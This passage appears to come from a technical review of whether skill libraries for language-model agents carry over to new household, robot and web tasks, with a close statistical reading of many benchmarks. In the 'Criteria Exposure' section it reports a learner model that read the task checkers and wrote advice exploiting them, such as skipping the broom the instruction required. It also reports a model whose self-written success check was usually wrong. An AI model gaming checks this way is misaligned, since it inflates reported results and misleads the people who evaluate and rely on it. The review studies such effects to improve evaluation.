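| SLIM | 72 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| SKILL0 | 74 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 21 |
| SkillRL | 79 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 24 |
| Skill0.5 | 81 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 31 |

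The counts also show that the tasks came from ALFWorld's seen rooms, since there are 87 + 53 = 140 and the number of each type matches exactly. So the agents faced new types of chore, but only in rooms from the benchmark's training set. They may not have visited all of those rooms, because they trained on only three of the six types. The unseen rooms contain another 58 Look, Heat and Pick2 tasks. Adding them would have more than doubled the held-out sample, to 111, and tested the agents on new chores in new rooms.

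SkillRL solves nine more tasks than GRPO on the training types (90.8 percent against 80.5) and one more on the held-out types (45.3 against 43.4). If the two agents' results are treated as independent, the standard error is about 5 points for the first lead and 10 for the second. The lead is 8.4 points smaller on the held-out types, but that difference has a standard error of about 11, so the results are compatible with the library's benefit either disappearing on new types of chore or carrying over completely.

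SkillRL's results vary widely across the three held-out types. It solves 12 of the 16 Heat tasks, against 2 for the untrained model, but only 3 of the 24 Pick2 tasks, the same as the untrained model. When Xia and colleagues trained SkillRL on all six types, it succeeded on 87.5 percent of Pick2 tasks. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, and Zhu and colleagues stop each attempt after 30 actions, where the *Action-Value Calibration* paper allows 50. A tight limit hurts most on tasks with two objects. Still, what SkillRL learned from moving one object doesn't seem to carry over to moving two.

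Skill0.5 solves seven more held-out tasks than SkillRL, a lead of 13.2 points. Five of the seven are Pick2 tasks. The standard error is nearly 10 points, so the 95 percent interval for the lead runs from about −6 to +32 points.

Both agents attempted the same 53 tasks, so a paired test might be more favourable to Skill0.5. The lead would pass the usual 5 percent threshold only if SkillRL solved at most one task that Skill0.5 failed, which would be surprisingly close agreement. In *SkillAligner*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran three untrained models on 134 ALFWorld tasks with and without skills, and adding the skills changed the outcome on 27 to 45 percent of them. If Skill0.5 and SkillRL disagreed on 15 of the 53 tasks (28 percent), the split would be 11 to 4 in Skill0.5's favour, which gives a p-value of about 0.12. The lead is encouraging but doesn't establish that Skill0.5 is better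 on new types of chore, and these calculations leave out variation between training runs.

### Using a new skill and transferring an old one

During the test on held-out types, the agent receives skills written for those types. For a task such as putting a hot potato in the fridge, it can retrieve "Direct Post-Heat Placement", an instruction to take the heated object straight to its destination. The agent has not seen this skill before, but the skill comes from SkillRL's library, which o3 wrote from attempts at all the types of chore, including Heat.

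The experiment therefore tests whether an agent that learned to follow instructions for three types of chore can follow new instructions for three others. Testing whether learned skills transfer would require giving the agent a Heat task with only the skills from Pick, Cool and Clean. The agent would then have to work out that it could adapt a skill for the fridge to the microwave.

An agent's ability to use new skills is worth testing because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, libraries in practice grow through user contributions, so agents will often encounter skills they did not train with. But a good score on this test doesn't show that a skill library works beyond the tasks it was learned from, because somebody has already learned how to do each new type of task and written that down.

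This also changes the comparison with GRPO, which gets no skills. SkillRL has written instructions for the held-out chores and solves only one more of them than GRPO does. Skill0.5 solves eight more than GRPO, but some of that lead may come from having the instructions. Giving the GRPO agent the same skills, or taking them away from Skill0.5 on the held-out types, would help show how much, but Zhu and colleagues report neither test.

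The 12 general skills come from the same library, so o3 could draw on attempts at Look, Heat and Pick2 when writing these skills. Skill0.5 then trains them into the model's weights, so the model may have learned something about the held-out types during training.

The test also suits some methods better than others. SKILL0, for example, learns to work without skills in its prompt but is given some on the held-out task types. It had 21 successes under this changed setup, and might have had more or fewer if it had worked from its weights alone.

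Relevant skills can also do harm. In the SkillAligner experiment, each agent received the five closest matches from a general library covering household, web and question-answering tasks. With these skills, Qwen3-8B solved 36 ALFWorld tasks that it had failed without them, but failed 24 that it had solved. Its average rose by 9 points despite this negative transfer on individual tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, gained 22 tasks and lost 14.

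Much of this harm seems avoidable. SkillAligner has the model rewrite the retrieved skills before it starts the task, removing whatever doesn't fit the task or the available commands and resolving contradictions between skills. Qwen3-8B succeeded 80.6 percent of the time with the rewritten guide, compared with 61.9 percent with the raw skills and 53.0 percent without any. In a control, the model wrote a guide from only the task and the list of commands, and its success rate was 56.7 percent. The skills therefore contained useful information that the model could not supply itself, and the model used that information far better after adapting it.

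### Transfer without any skills

Even without a skill library, some of what an agent learns carries over to new types of chore. In Zhu and colleagues' results, GRPO alone raises the success rate by 60 points on the training types and by 25 on the held-out types.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, found something similar with a different split. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on Pick, Look, Clean and Heat tasks and held out Cool and Pick2. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised success on Cool from 42.8 to 58.1 percent and on Pick2 from 21.2 to 36.0 percent. Their own method, which trains the agent over up to three attempts at each task with a written reflection after each failure, reached 81.0 percent on Cool and 50.2 percent on Pick2. The reflections are about the task at hand, so the agent learns how to learn from its own mistakes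 and doesn't need anyone to write skills for the new task type. These scores can't be compared directly with Skill0.5's because the model, split and training all differ.

The scaffold can matter even more. Kim and colleagues trained agents without skills on Pick2 alone and tested them on all six task types. The plainest scaffold had a one-line description of each command. The richest included an explanation of when each command works and how it combines with others, a list of the kinds of command currently available, and what the agent was carrying. Over three training runs, agents trained with GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO, succeeded on an average of 28.8 percent of tasks in the plain scaffold and 73.4 percent in the rich one. On Cool, which they had never practised, the average rose from 0 to 51.4 percent.

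Many skills contain something close to a description of when to use a command. Kim and colleagues also note that most ALFWorld studies give the agent a complete list of feasible commands at every step. When the agent reaches the microwave, the list shows that it can heat the potato, even if it has never heated anything before. An improvement on held-out task types could easily come from the scaffold rather than from the learned skills.

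They also kept the chores the same but renamed the 13 commands and merged them into five. With the new commands, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 2.7 percent of tasks after GRPO training in the plain scaffold, compared with 13.5 percent without training, even though it had practised these types of chore.

### Overtraining and old habits

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, SkillRL's success on its training tasks keeps rising, but late in training its scores fall on both the held-out types and new tasks of the training types. Skill0.5's scores don't decline in this way. SLIM's scores fluctuate, and SKILL0's score on the held-out types stays low.

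Zhu and colleagues take the decline as evidence that SkillRL memorises actions and stops adapting to its skills. That is plausible, but the plot includes only methods with skills. If plain GRPO, which has no skills, declined similarly, the cause would be too much training on three types of chore, not the library. Each point on the held-out curve also has a standard error of about 7 points, so a small dip could be chance.

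The decline may also affect the final comparison. If the scores in the table come from the end of training, SkillRL would have done better with an earlier version of the model. An experimenter could choose that version without using scores on the held-out types, because the score on new tasks of the training types also falls.

In one reported failure, SkillRL had to put a hot potato in the fridge. It heated the potato and carried it to the fridge, but then cooled it, as it had learned to do in Cool tasks. Its prompt included the skill for placing heated objects, but skills for this type of task made up only about 12 percent of the roughly 1,600 tokens of advice. Skill0.5 had about 200 tokens of advice and completed the task in seven steps. In another failure, SKILL0 had to examine a bowl under a lamp. It carried the bowl to a side table and then repeatedly tried to pick up the lamp, even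 though its reasoning referred to the skill for switching it on. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common either mistake is.

The ablation removes one part of Skill0.5 at a time. Without the check on whether skills help, the agent solves 28 of the 53 held-out tasks instead of 31, and its success rate on the training types falls from 93.1 to 89.6 percent. Without the training on general skills, it solves 27 held-out tasks, and its success rate on the training types falls to 85.1 percent. Zhu and colleagues call the second result a "catastrophic decline", which is a strong term for a loss of four held-out tasks and seven tasks of the training types.

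Both reduced versions of Skill0.5 still solve more held-out tasks than any competing method, though the margins could be due to chance. The two versions share ordinary GRPO training with a few task-specific skills in the prompt. That combination alone might account for most of Skill0.5's advantage, so it would be useful to test an agent that has nothing else.

### Held-out product categories

For WebShop, Zhu and colleagues sorted the requests into seven categories by keyword. They trained the agents on 3,320 requests for apparel, electronics, footwear and other products, and held out accessories, beauty and health, and home decor. As on ALFWorld, the methods with skill libraries received skills for the held-out categories during the test. The table gives success rates in percent.

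| Agent | Training categories (454 requests) | Held-out categories (207 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no skills | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| GRPO, no skills | 33.6 | 32.3 |
| SLIM | 33.7 | 33.8 |
| SKILL0 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| SkillRL | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Skill0.5 | 40.4 | 40.6 |

The held-out categories are barely harder than the training categories. SkillRL leads GRPO by 4.7 points on the training categories and 4.4 on the held-out ones, so it keeps nearly all of its lead. Skill0.5 leads SkillRL by 2.1 points on the training categories and 3.9 on the held-out ones. These differences have standard errors of about 3 points for the training categories and 5 for the held-out ones, so none of the four leads is clearly different from zero.

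Holding out a product category changes what the agent shops for but, unlike holding out Pick2, doesn't change what it has to do. Whether the customer wants a lamp or shoes, the agent searches, compares, selects options and buys, and the reward follows the same formula. Zhu and colleagues say that the held-out categories need product-matching rules that are absent from training, but the change seems milder than that, since even GRPO, with no instructions for the new categories, loses only 1.3 points.

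As with Bamboogle, the agents seem to have been scored in different ways. The "other" category has 100 test requests, so a single pass would give whole percentages. SLIM and the untrained agents have whole percentages, but GRPO, SkillRL, SKILL0 and Skill0.5 do not. Zhu and colleagues' WebShop agents are also much weaker than those in Xia and colleagues' experiment, and still fail most requests in the categories they trained on. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, SkillRL succeeded on 72.7 percent of WebShop tasks and GRPO on 66.1 percent.

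## Robot tasks: moving a library to another benchmark

An agent in ALFWorld can heat a potato with a typed command, but a robot has to find the potato with a camera, grip it and get it through the microwave door, so a good procedure can fail because a height is off by a few centimetres. Robot benchmarks also use different robots, commands and simulators, as well as different tasks. Skill libraries have helped robots with new arrangements of familiar tasks, but they added little when researchers moved them from one benchmark to two others. On one of the new benchmarks the agent had almost no room to improve, and on the other it never called the skills.

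In the four studies below, a language model controls the robot mainly by writing Python programs. The programs call ready-made functions that locate an object in an image, move the arm or close the gripper. A random seed sets the starting positions of the objects.

### New starting positions, and skills from another task

In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system called RoboSkill on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks such as putting a cup in a microwave and closing the door. After solving a task, the agent saves a skill containing advice, working code and notes on what failed. The researchers built skills on one seed of each task and tested them on four others, for 40 tests per model. The agent had four hours for each test and could reset the scene and start again.

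| Model | First attempts that succeeded, without → with skills | Tasks eventually solved | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29 → 39 of 40 | 40 → 40 | 18.5 → 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 → 21 | 33 → 39 | 94.5 → 35.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 34 → 39 | 39 → 40 | 34.8 → 12.5 |
| Opus 5 | 24 → 32 | 40 → 40 | 80.9 → 22.3 |

Three of the four models eventually solve almost everything without skills, so the final success rate could hardly rise. First attempts had more room for improvement, and skills raised the total number of first-attempt successes from 98 to 131 of 160. But these tests are in-distribution. The agent could choose up to three skills for each task, and all four models always put the skill learned on that same task first.

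Xie and colleagues also gave two models only a skill from a different task. GPT-5.6 Sol's successful first attempts rose from 15 to 22 of 50, while Opus 5's fell from 30 to 28. Sol's success rate therefore rose by 14 points, compared with 40 points when it had a single skill from the same task in the 40-test comparison. The standard error of the 14-point gain is about 10 points if the two sets of results are independent and about 7 with typical pairing, so even Sol's gain is uncertain.

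Both models finished sooner with the other task's skill, and Opus's average time fell from 77 to 44 minutes. But that average includes failed tests, which an agent can end early by giving up, and the paper doesn't report how many tasks the agents eventually solved in this experiment. Some pairs of tasks are also more alike than others. One pair involves putting different groceries in a basket, while in another, one task is to put a bowl in a drawer and the other is to put a book in a desk caddy. Separate results for each pair would show whether the gain comes only from the similar ones.

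### What the learner knows about the success criteria

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, moved libraries much further. They first built the libraries on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot, and a separate learner, Claude Opus 5.5, read records of the robot's attempts and revised the library over five rounds. Each library contains skills, which are functions that run only if the robot's program calls them, and memory entries, which are written advice that always appears in the prompt.

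Every such benchmark includes a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. In the condition Huang and colleagues call Criteria Exposure, the learner reads the checker's code and sees each attempt's score and the stages it passed. In the other condition, it sees the attempts but is told only whether each one succeeded. GPT-6 Astra does not read the criteria in either condition.

Exposure matters because checkers often require things missing from the instructions. In one RoboDojo task, the robot has to press two red buttons a given number of times and then confirm with a blue button. The attempt counts only if the robot presses blue exactly twice, once after each group of red presses. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of another robot system, OpenRUA, in which about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a success condition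 that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

On 16 RoboDojo tasks whose success criteria did not match their instructions, the robot succeeded 51.6 percent of the time with libraries from the exposed learner and 27.8 percent with libraries from the other learner. Huang and colleagues then rewrote the criteria to match the instructions and rejudged the same attempts. The exposed learner's lead disappeared, with success rates of 45.0 percent for its libraries and 47.2 percent for the other learner's. One entry in the exposed learner's memory recommends carrying blocks into a dustpan by hand, because the checker does not require the broom specified in the instruction.

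A library like this can work very well on new layouts of the tasks it was learned from and still help little on other tasks. Across all 25 learned tasks, under the original criteria, the success rate was 24.6 percent with an empty library, 47.8 percent with the library learned without exposure, and 62.0 percent with the one learned with exposure. Based on these scores alone, the library learned with exposure would be the best choice.

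### From RoboDojo to LIBERO-PRO and RoboCasa365

For the transfer tests, Opus 5.5 condensed the libraries from ten RoboDojo tasks into one library per condition, leaving out advice that only described how a checker works. Huang and colleagues tried these libraries on ten other RoboDojo tasks and then on two other benchmarks: LIBERO-PRO, which uses modified LIBERO tasks with one arm at a table, and RoboCasa365, in which a robot moves around a kitchen. They matched the basic robot commands across the benchmarks and had the libraries translated to fit. For comparison, they also made libraries from ten other RoboCasa365 tasks.

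| Tasks tested | Source of the library | Empty library | Library without exposure | Library with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new RoboDojo tasks | RoboDojo | 65 of 200 | 80 | 71 |
| Six LIBERO-PRO tasks | RoboDojo | 45 of 60 | 48 | 46 |
| Ten RoboCasa365 tasks | RoboDojo | 22 of 100 | 24 | 24 |
| Ten RoboCasa365 tasks | Other RoboCasa365 tasks | 22 of 100 | 33 | 29 |

The exposed learner led by 14 points on its own tasks, but that lead didn't carry over to any other tasks. On new RoboDojo tasks, its library solved nine fewer episodes than the other library. When moved to another benchmark, neither library added more than three successes.

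Records of which skills the robot's programs called are more informative than these small differences. With a translated library, the programs called no skills in any of the 200 RoboCasa365 episodes. On LIBERO-PRO, they called skills in 5 of 60 episodes with one library and 12 of 60 with the other. With the libraries learned on other RoboCasa365 tasks, they called skills from those libraries in 158 of 200 episodes.

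The RoboDojo skills covered grasping objects from above and placing them on a table. Most RoboCasa365 tasks require the robot to drive to the right spot and then open doors, turn knobs, pull out drawers or reach into racks. The RoboDojo libraries didn't cover driving, since the RoboDojo robot stays in one place. The agent's measurement habits didn't transfer either. On RoboDojo it had learned to position things to the millimetre, but on RoboCasa365 its estimates of the height of an object's top were off by 2 to 8 cm.

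The libraries from other RoboCasa365 tasks dealt with these difficulties. They covered where to stop in front of a door, how to swing a hinged part around its axis, and what to do when the arm is near the limit of its joints. The source tasks included closing a toaster oven and turning on a tap, and the test tasks included opening a cabinet and turning off a stove. A library can therefore help with new tasks if the same things make both sets of tasks hard. The gains of 11 and 7 episodes have standard errors of about 6 if the results are independent, so the scores alone leave some doubt about whether the libraries were responsible, but the high call rate makes it more plausible that they were.

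A library can affect the robot even if its skills are never called, because its memory entries are always in the prompt. One entry, from the learner without exposure, advises the robot to open its gripper fully on every move with an empty hand. On the new RoboDojo tasks, the robot called a skill in only 5 percent of episodes with that library, but it opened its gripper fully on 91 percent of empty-handed moves, compared with 35 percent with an empty library. For written advice, a researcher can instead count how often the agent does what the advice recommends.

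### Why a ceiling hides both benefit and harm

Before choosing the six LIBERO-PRO tasks, Huang and colleagues ran the agent with an empty library on 40 tasks, with five seeds each. It solved 188 of the 200 episodes, so even a perfect library could have raised the success rate by only 6 percentage points.

Harm is also hard to see when scores are near the maximum, even though they have plenty of room to fall. A robot that solves a task easily usually has time to spare, so bad advice can waste some of it without causing a failure. The exposed RoboDojo library, for example, led the robot to re-measure positions before most actions. In a task that required inserting three tubes in a rack within 500 actions, re-measuring took 116 actions per episode instead of 40, and successes fell from 12 to 6 of 20. In one failed attempt, all three tubes were in the rack when the actions ran out, but the arms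 hadn't returned to their starting position. With a higher limit, the extra re-measuring might have slowed the robot without making it fail more often.

Selecting the six tasks that the agent had sometimes failed helped only a little, because the robot still solved at least 8 of 10 episodes on four of them with every library. Nearly all the differences between libraries came from the other two tasks, putting a book in the back of a caddy and putting a mug in a microwave. On these two tasks combined, the robot solved 8 of 20 episodes with the empty library, 11 with the library learned without exposure and 8 with the exposed one.

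Selecting hard tasks also carries a risk, because some tasks look hard due to bad luck. With an empty library, the agent solved 60 percent of episodes on the six tasks in the initial run (18 of 30), but 75 percent in the final comparison. If the researchers had compared the libraries with the initial run, they would have credited the libraries with about 15 percentage points that the agent could reach without them.

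A library's effect should be easiest to detect on tasks where the agent succeeds only some of the time. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on five families of simulated robot tasks, with and without a library that each model built as it worked. The library added 12.0 points on average where a model scored between 30 and 80 percent without one, and 0.9 points where it scored above 80. It added 3.0 points below 30 percent, but that figure comes from just two combinations of model and task family.

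Even where scores have room to improve, part of an apparent gain can be luck. Wang and colleagues looked at 276 combinations of model and task in which two full runs without a library had scored zero. A third run without a library scored above zero in 22.5 percent of these cases, and a run with a library did so in 32.5 percent.

Reports on skill transfer should therefore state how often the agent called a skill and how many test episodes it failed without skills. If the agent never called the skills, an unchanged score is little evidence of whether they would have worked. If it called them in most episodes and there were many failures to fix, the same score is evidence against the library. Skill calls and failures without skills should be added to the five quantities that Li and colleagues say robot papers rarely state: cost, variance, whether the agent can see the judge, how often the judge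 is wrong, and how simulation relates to reality.

### ASPIRE: libraries from 0, 25, 50 and 90 tasks

How much a library can raise the success rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In *ASPIRE*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the long LIBERO-PRO tasks, where it succeeded in only 4.7 percent of episodes with an empty library. The agent ran on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had to write one program per task without seeing any result. Huang and colleagues' agent used a newer model and could check the outcome of each step. With an empty library, it solved 41 of 50 episodes on one version of these long tasks.

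Each skill in ASPIRE describes a failure, how to repair it and when the repair applies, often with a code sketch. A skill enters the library only after a second agent reproduces the success. Lu and colleagues collected skills on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 shorter tasks, and saved the library at several sizes. They then froze it and tested it on ten long tasks, each in a version with moved objects and a version with a changed task. The table gives success rates in percent.

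| Source tasks in the library | Moved objects | Changed task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 5.6 | 21.8 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 29.2 | 21.5 |
| 90 | 22.6 | 38.3 | 30.5 |

The source and test tasks are more alike here than in the transfer from RoboDojo, because both belong to the LIBERO family and the agent uses the same robot functions throughout. Still, the test tasks are new and longer, and the gain of 26 points is large. The 50 seeds per task make the gain look more precise than it is, since all 50 test the same program. Treating each of the 20 task versions as one observation gives a standard error of about 9 points, which is small enough to conclude that the full library helped.

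Individual task versions did not improve as steadily as the average. When the library grew from 50 to 90 source tasks, the success rate rose on seven task versions, fell on eight and stayed at zero on five. The average went up because the rises were larger than the falls. On one version of a task with soup and tomato sauce, the success rate was 78 percent with no library, 68 with 25 source tasks, 2 with 50 and 70 with 90. On ten of the 20 versions, the agent never succeeded even with the full library. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that old entries can become misleading and hurt individual tasks, because ASPIRE checks a skill only when it enters the library. With only one program per task version, though, some of these swings may come from chance differences in what the model wrote.

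ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 97.9 percent on the same suite when the agent is allowed to debug its programs on each task first, so a repeat with current models would need different tasks or a stricter limit on feedback.

Lu and colleagues also gave three skills from simulation to an agent programming a real two-armed robot, which had a different body and different commands from the simulated one. With the skills, the agent's program lifted a can in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 13, and succeeded on a drawer task in 11 of 20, up from 0. It put a bowl on a plate in all 20 attempts with or without the skill, but the agent used 5.1 million tokens with it and 8.7 million without it. As with RoboSkill, measuring effort can reveal a benefit when the success rate is already too high to show one. The researchers chose the matching skill for each task, so the experiment doesn't test whether an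 agent would have found it.

### Libraries written by another model

Wang and colleagues also gave one model the libraries of two others and tested it on RoboLab, a set of 105 simulated tasks with cluttered scenes. The agent has two hours to develop a program for each task, and a separate judge then runs the program from ten starting positions the agent has never seen. These are the results for GPT-5.6-sol.

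| Library given to GPT-5.6-sol | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9 |
| Its own | 42.4 |
| Written by Kimi-k3 | 55.7 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5 | 60.6 |

The model did worse with its own library than with none (negative transfer), but much better with either of the other two. So it could use a library, and the problem was the content of its own. Its entries are mostly procedures for locating particular objects, with few checks on whether a grasp has worked. In failures the researchers inspected, the model reused thresholds and offsets from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they had failed in the new scene. Kimi-k3's library has more general routines, such as using the measured gap between the gripper's fingers to tell whether they are holding anything.

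For each task, GPT-5.6-sol received the library as it was before the donor model attempted that task, so it couldn't contain the donor's solution. It could contain skills from earlier RoboLab tasks, and in that respect the test resembles the one with libraries from other RoboCasa365 tasks. The experiment used only one library from each donor, and another Opus library might do better or worse. In most of its RoboLab runs, Opus read the files describing the scene, as the rules allowed, so some of its skills may rely on exact shapes that a physical robot would have to measure.

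Wang and colleagues also logged skill use, and found that some skills were reused in a different simulator. In the first half of RoboLab, 52 percent of Opus's programs imported skills that it had written in an earlier simulator with different commands, as did 42 percent of Kimi-k3's. GPT-5.6-sol made only three such imports, and the other two models made none. The imported skills were mostly for controlling the arm and gripping objects. Opus and Kimi-k3 had two hours per task to test and adapt old skills, which may be why they used them so much more than the agent with the translated RoboDojo libraries did.

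RoboSkill's skills also worked for another model. Xie and colleagues gave Kimi K3 skills written by four stronger models, and its success rate on first attempts rose from 12 percent to between 42 and 66 percent, depending on which model wrote the skills. However, each skill was tested on the task it came from, and one of the five test seeds had been used to write it.

Mistakes pass from task to task in the same way. In one SEAR experiment without an outside judge, Opus used sixteen attempts to write its own check for whether an object was in place. The check reported success 699 times in later practice and was wrong 91 percent of the time. Because a reported success ended the attempt, the robot usually stopped without trying another grasp. Opus saved the check's result in its library as a fact, which carried over to every later session. That run scored 4.6 percent, while two others with the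 same setup scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

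## Web tasks: new websites, and familiar websites that change

Researchers test web skills on sites the agent has never seen and on altered versions of sites it knows. They test on altered versions because websites change, so a skill can face new conditions even on the site where the agent learned it. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had to move their robot libraries to another simulator to test them under new conditions.

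In tests from 2024, stored workflows helped agents choose better single actions on unfamiliar websites, but the agents still completed fewer than 3 percent of whole tasks. In a second experiment, on familiar websites, a redesign lowered the success rate of agents with skills by 11 percentage points on average, and a pop-up lowered it by 24. The main results don't include an agent without skills for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the drop is due to the skills.

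### Mind2Web's three test sets

WebShop simulates a single shop, while *Mind2Web* (2023) covers more than a hundred websites, grouped into broad domains such as shopping. Its training set has 1,009 tasks from 73 websites, and its three test sets differ from the training set by increasing amounts.

| Test set | What is new | Tasks | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | The task, on a website from the training set | 252 | 69 |
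| Cross-website | The website, in a domain from the training set | 177 | 10 per domain |
| Cross-domain | The whole domain (information or services) | 912 | 73 |

*AdaptAgent* (2024) found that many tasks in the cross-task set are worded much like training tasks, which could inflate scores. It therefore pooled the tasks from each website and moved those least similar to any other task into a new test set.

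Mind2Web divides each task into a fixed number of steps. At each step, the agent must choose an element of the page, such as a button or text box, and what to do with it. A step succeeds if both choices are right, and a task succeeds only if every step does. An agent can therefore get most steps right and still complete almost no tasks.

### How Agent Workflow Memory extracts a workflow

*Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM; Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent short written routines taken from earlier runs. It prompts a language model to extract the parts of one or more runs that are likely to recur. For example, if the task was to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered, the model would keep the routine for finding a product and replace "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name.

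Each workflow has a one-line description and a series of steps. Each step contains a description of the page, the reasoning behind the next action, and the action. The agent reads the workflows as text in its prompt and still chooses every action itself.

The offline version of AWM puts all the training examples from a website into one prompt, extracts workflows from them, and keeps this library frozen during the test. The online version needs no training examples. It attempts a test task, uses a model to judge whether the attempt succeeded, and if so adds workflows from that attempt to its library before the next task.

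For the cross-website test, the offline version received workflows from other sites in the same domain. For the cross-domain test, it received workflows selected at random from all the training domains. The table shows the percentage of steps each agent got right using GPT-4, and the percentage of whole tasks in brackets. MindAct is an earlier agent that uses no workflows and chooses page elements in a multiple-choice format.

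| Agent | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 36.2 (2.0) | 30.1 (2.0) | 18.6 (1.0) |
| AWM, offline | 45.1 (4.8) | 33.7 (2.3) | 32.6 (0.7) |
| AWM, online | 43.6 (4.0) | 33.9 (1.6) | 35.5 (1.7) |

Both versions beat MindAct on steps in all three tests. The offline version leads by 8.9 points on the cross-task set, 3.6 on new websites and 14.0 on the cross-domain set. The online version leads by 7.4, 3.8 and 16.9 points. Neither version's lead grows steadily as the test tasks get further from the training tasks, though the small leads on new websites come from the smallest test set. According to the paper's abstract, the online version's lead grows from 8.9 to 14.0 points, but those are the offline version's figures.

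The offline version's large lead in new domains is also suspicious because its workflows were selected at random from other kinds of website. It got nearly twice as many steps right as MindAct, but it seems unlikely that random workflows would help more in new domains than workflows from the same domain did on new websites. Much of the lead may come from the different formats in which AWM and MindAct present the task to the model. The proper no-skill baseline would be an agent that uses AWM's format without workflows.

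Synapse, another earlier agent, is a closer comparison for AWM on the cross-task set. It shows the model complete training examples in a format like AWM's. With GPT-3.5, replacing those examples with workflows raised the share of correct steps from 30.6 to 34.6 percent. This 4-point gain is useful, but it is less than half of AWM's 8.9-point lead over MindAct with GPT-4, and it was measured on familiar websites.

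Workflows also made the agent's actions less accurate in one respect. Mind2Web has a separate score for how well the agent's action matches the correct one, regardless of which element it picked. On this score, AWM's offline version was below MindAct by 3.3 points on new tasks, 4.9 on new websites and 11.2 in new domains. Wang and colleagues suggest that workflows can lead the agent to take steps that don't fit the current page, which would plausibly happen more often on unfamiliar sites. The share of correct steps still rose because AWM was much better at picking the right element.

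In new domains, the offline version completed only about 6 of 912 whole tasks, and MindAct about 9. These are early results from models that are now far behind. With so few completed tasks, the step scores are better evidence of whether workflows carry over.

### Learning during the test

Testing an agent with a frozen library shows whether lessons from some websites help on others. The online version of AWM instead starts each website with no workflows and learns from the test tasks themselves, so its cross-domain score measures how quickly the agent can learn a new site by working on it, not transfer between domains.

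Someone who sends an agent to a site once needs a library that already works there, while a company that uses the same site every day may care more about how fast the agent improves. On Mind2Web, learning on the spot scored 1.5 points lower than the frozen library on familiar sites, about the same on new sites, and 2.9 points higher in new domains. We would expect this pattern if old workflows become less useful on sites that differ more from those they were learned on.

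An online score also depends on how many tasks the agent learns from. Wang and colleagues show this on the map tasks of WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on five working websites. The agent's success rate rose over roughly the first 40 tasks and then levelled off.

Many of WebArena's tasks also come from shared templates, so they are less varied than their number suggests. An agent that has found one postcode can reuse the same workflow to find the next. With GPT-4, AWM raised the success rate on the full benchmark from 15.0 to 35.5 percent. The gain was smaller on a subset with only one task per template, where the rate rose from 20.5 to 33.2 percent.

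AWM gained 20.5 points on the full benchmark and 12.7 on the subset. Some of the difference probably comes from near-repeats in the full benchmark, but the agent also had less to learn from on the subset, which has only 197 tasks. The 12.7-point gain is about three times its standard error, which is good evidence that workflows learned from some task templates helped with others on the same site.

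AWM has done less well in later experiments. In *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), AWM with GPT-4.1 scored 27.7 percent on WebArena, compared with 28.1 percent for the same model without workflows. AWM originally scored 35.5 percent with the original GPT-4, a weaker model, which suggests that the two setups differ in other ways too. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, AWM also scored slightly below the agent without workflows.

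Li and colleagues' own method, SkillAny, addresses a limitation that AWM has on any website. AWM gives the agent its workflows at the start of a task, but which workflow is useful may depend on a page the agent reaches halfway through. SkillAny cuts successful runs into short overlapping segments and turns the reusable ones into skills, each made of code and a written description. It then reruns the original task with the skill in place of the original actions, and keeps the skill only if a model still judges the run successful.

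At every step, SkillAny scores each skill against both the task and the current page:

score = *α* × similarity(task, description) + (1 − *α*) × similarity(page summary, description)

The similarities are between embeddings, and *α* sets the weight of the task. The agent sees five of the highest-scoring skills, chosen to avoid near-duplicates. A skill for changing an address can then appear when the agent reaches the account page, even if that page isn't in the task description.

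With GPT-4.1, SkillAny succeeded on 37.6 percent of tasks, 9.5 percentage points more than the agent without skills, and took 4.8 steps per task instead of 6.0. ASI, an earlier method that stores skills as Python functions, succeeded on 32.9 percent. Web skills can evidently still help a newer model. But SkillAny, like the online version of AWM, learned its skills during the test from the sites it was tested on, so its gain is not evidence that a library would work on a new site.

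### SkillShift-Bench: the same tasks on an altered site

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) keeps the task fixed and alters the website, whereas the tests so far use a new task or a different website. It has 355 tasks across three self-hosted web systems: GitLab, which programmers use to manage projects; Magento, which runs online shops; and WordPress, which people use to publish websites.

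Its first alteration, Contextual Shift, replaces each site with a different version. GitLab moves from version 12.0 to 16.0 and Magento from 1.9 to 2.4, with new menus, forms and page addresses. WordPress keeps its software and content but gets a different theme. A skill may then start from the wrong page or look for a menu that has moved.

After a page loads, Perceptual Shift changes its fonts, spacing and button styles, as well as the labels and tags in its code that agents and scripts use to find elements. Execution Shift covers the page with a pop-up that blocks every click until the agent closes it. The stored actions are still correct, but they have no effect until then. In the main experiments, the pop-up appears only once per task.

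Chen and colleagues checked by hand that every task remained solvable under every condition, and that the data, required functions and definition of success stayed the same. The agents learned on the old version of each site. Besides AWM and ASI, the experiment tested SkillWeaver, which explores a site and writes and debugs functions for it, and WALT, which turns a site's built-in features into tools with fixed inputs. Each method ran with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged with equal weight for each website.

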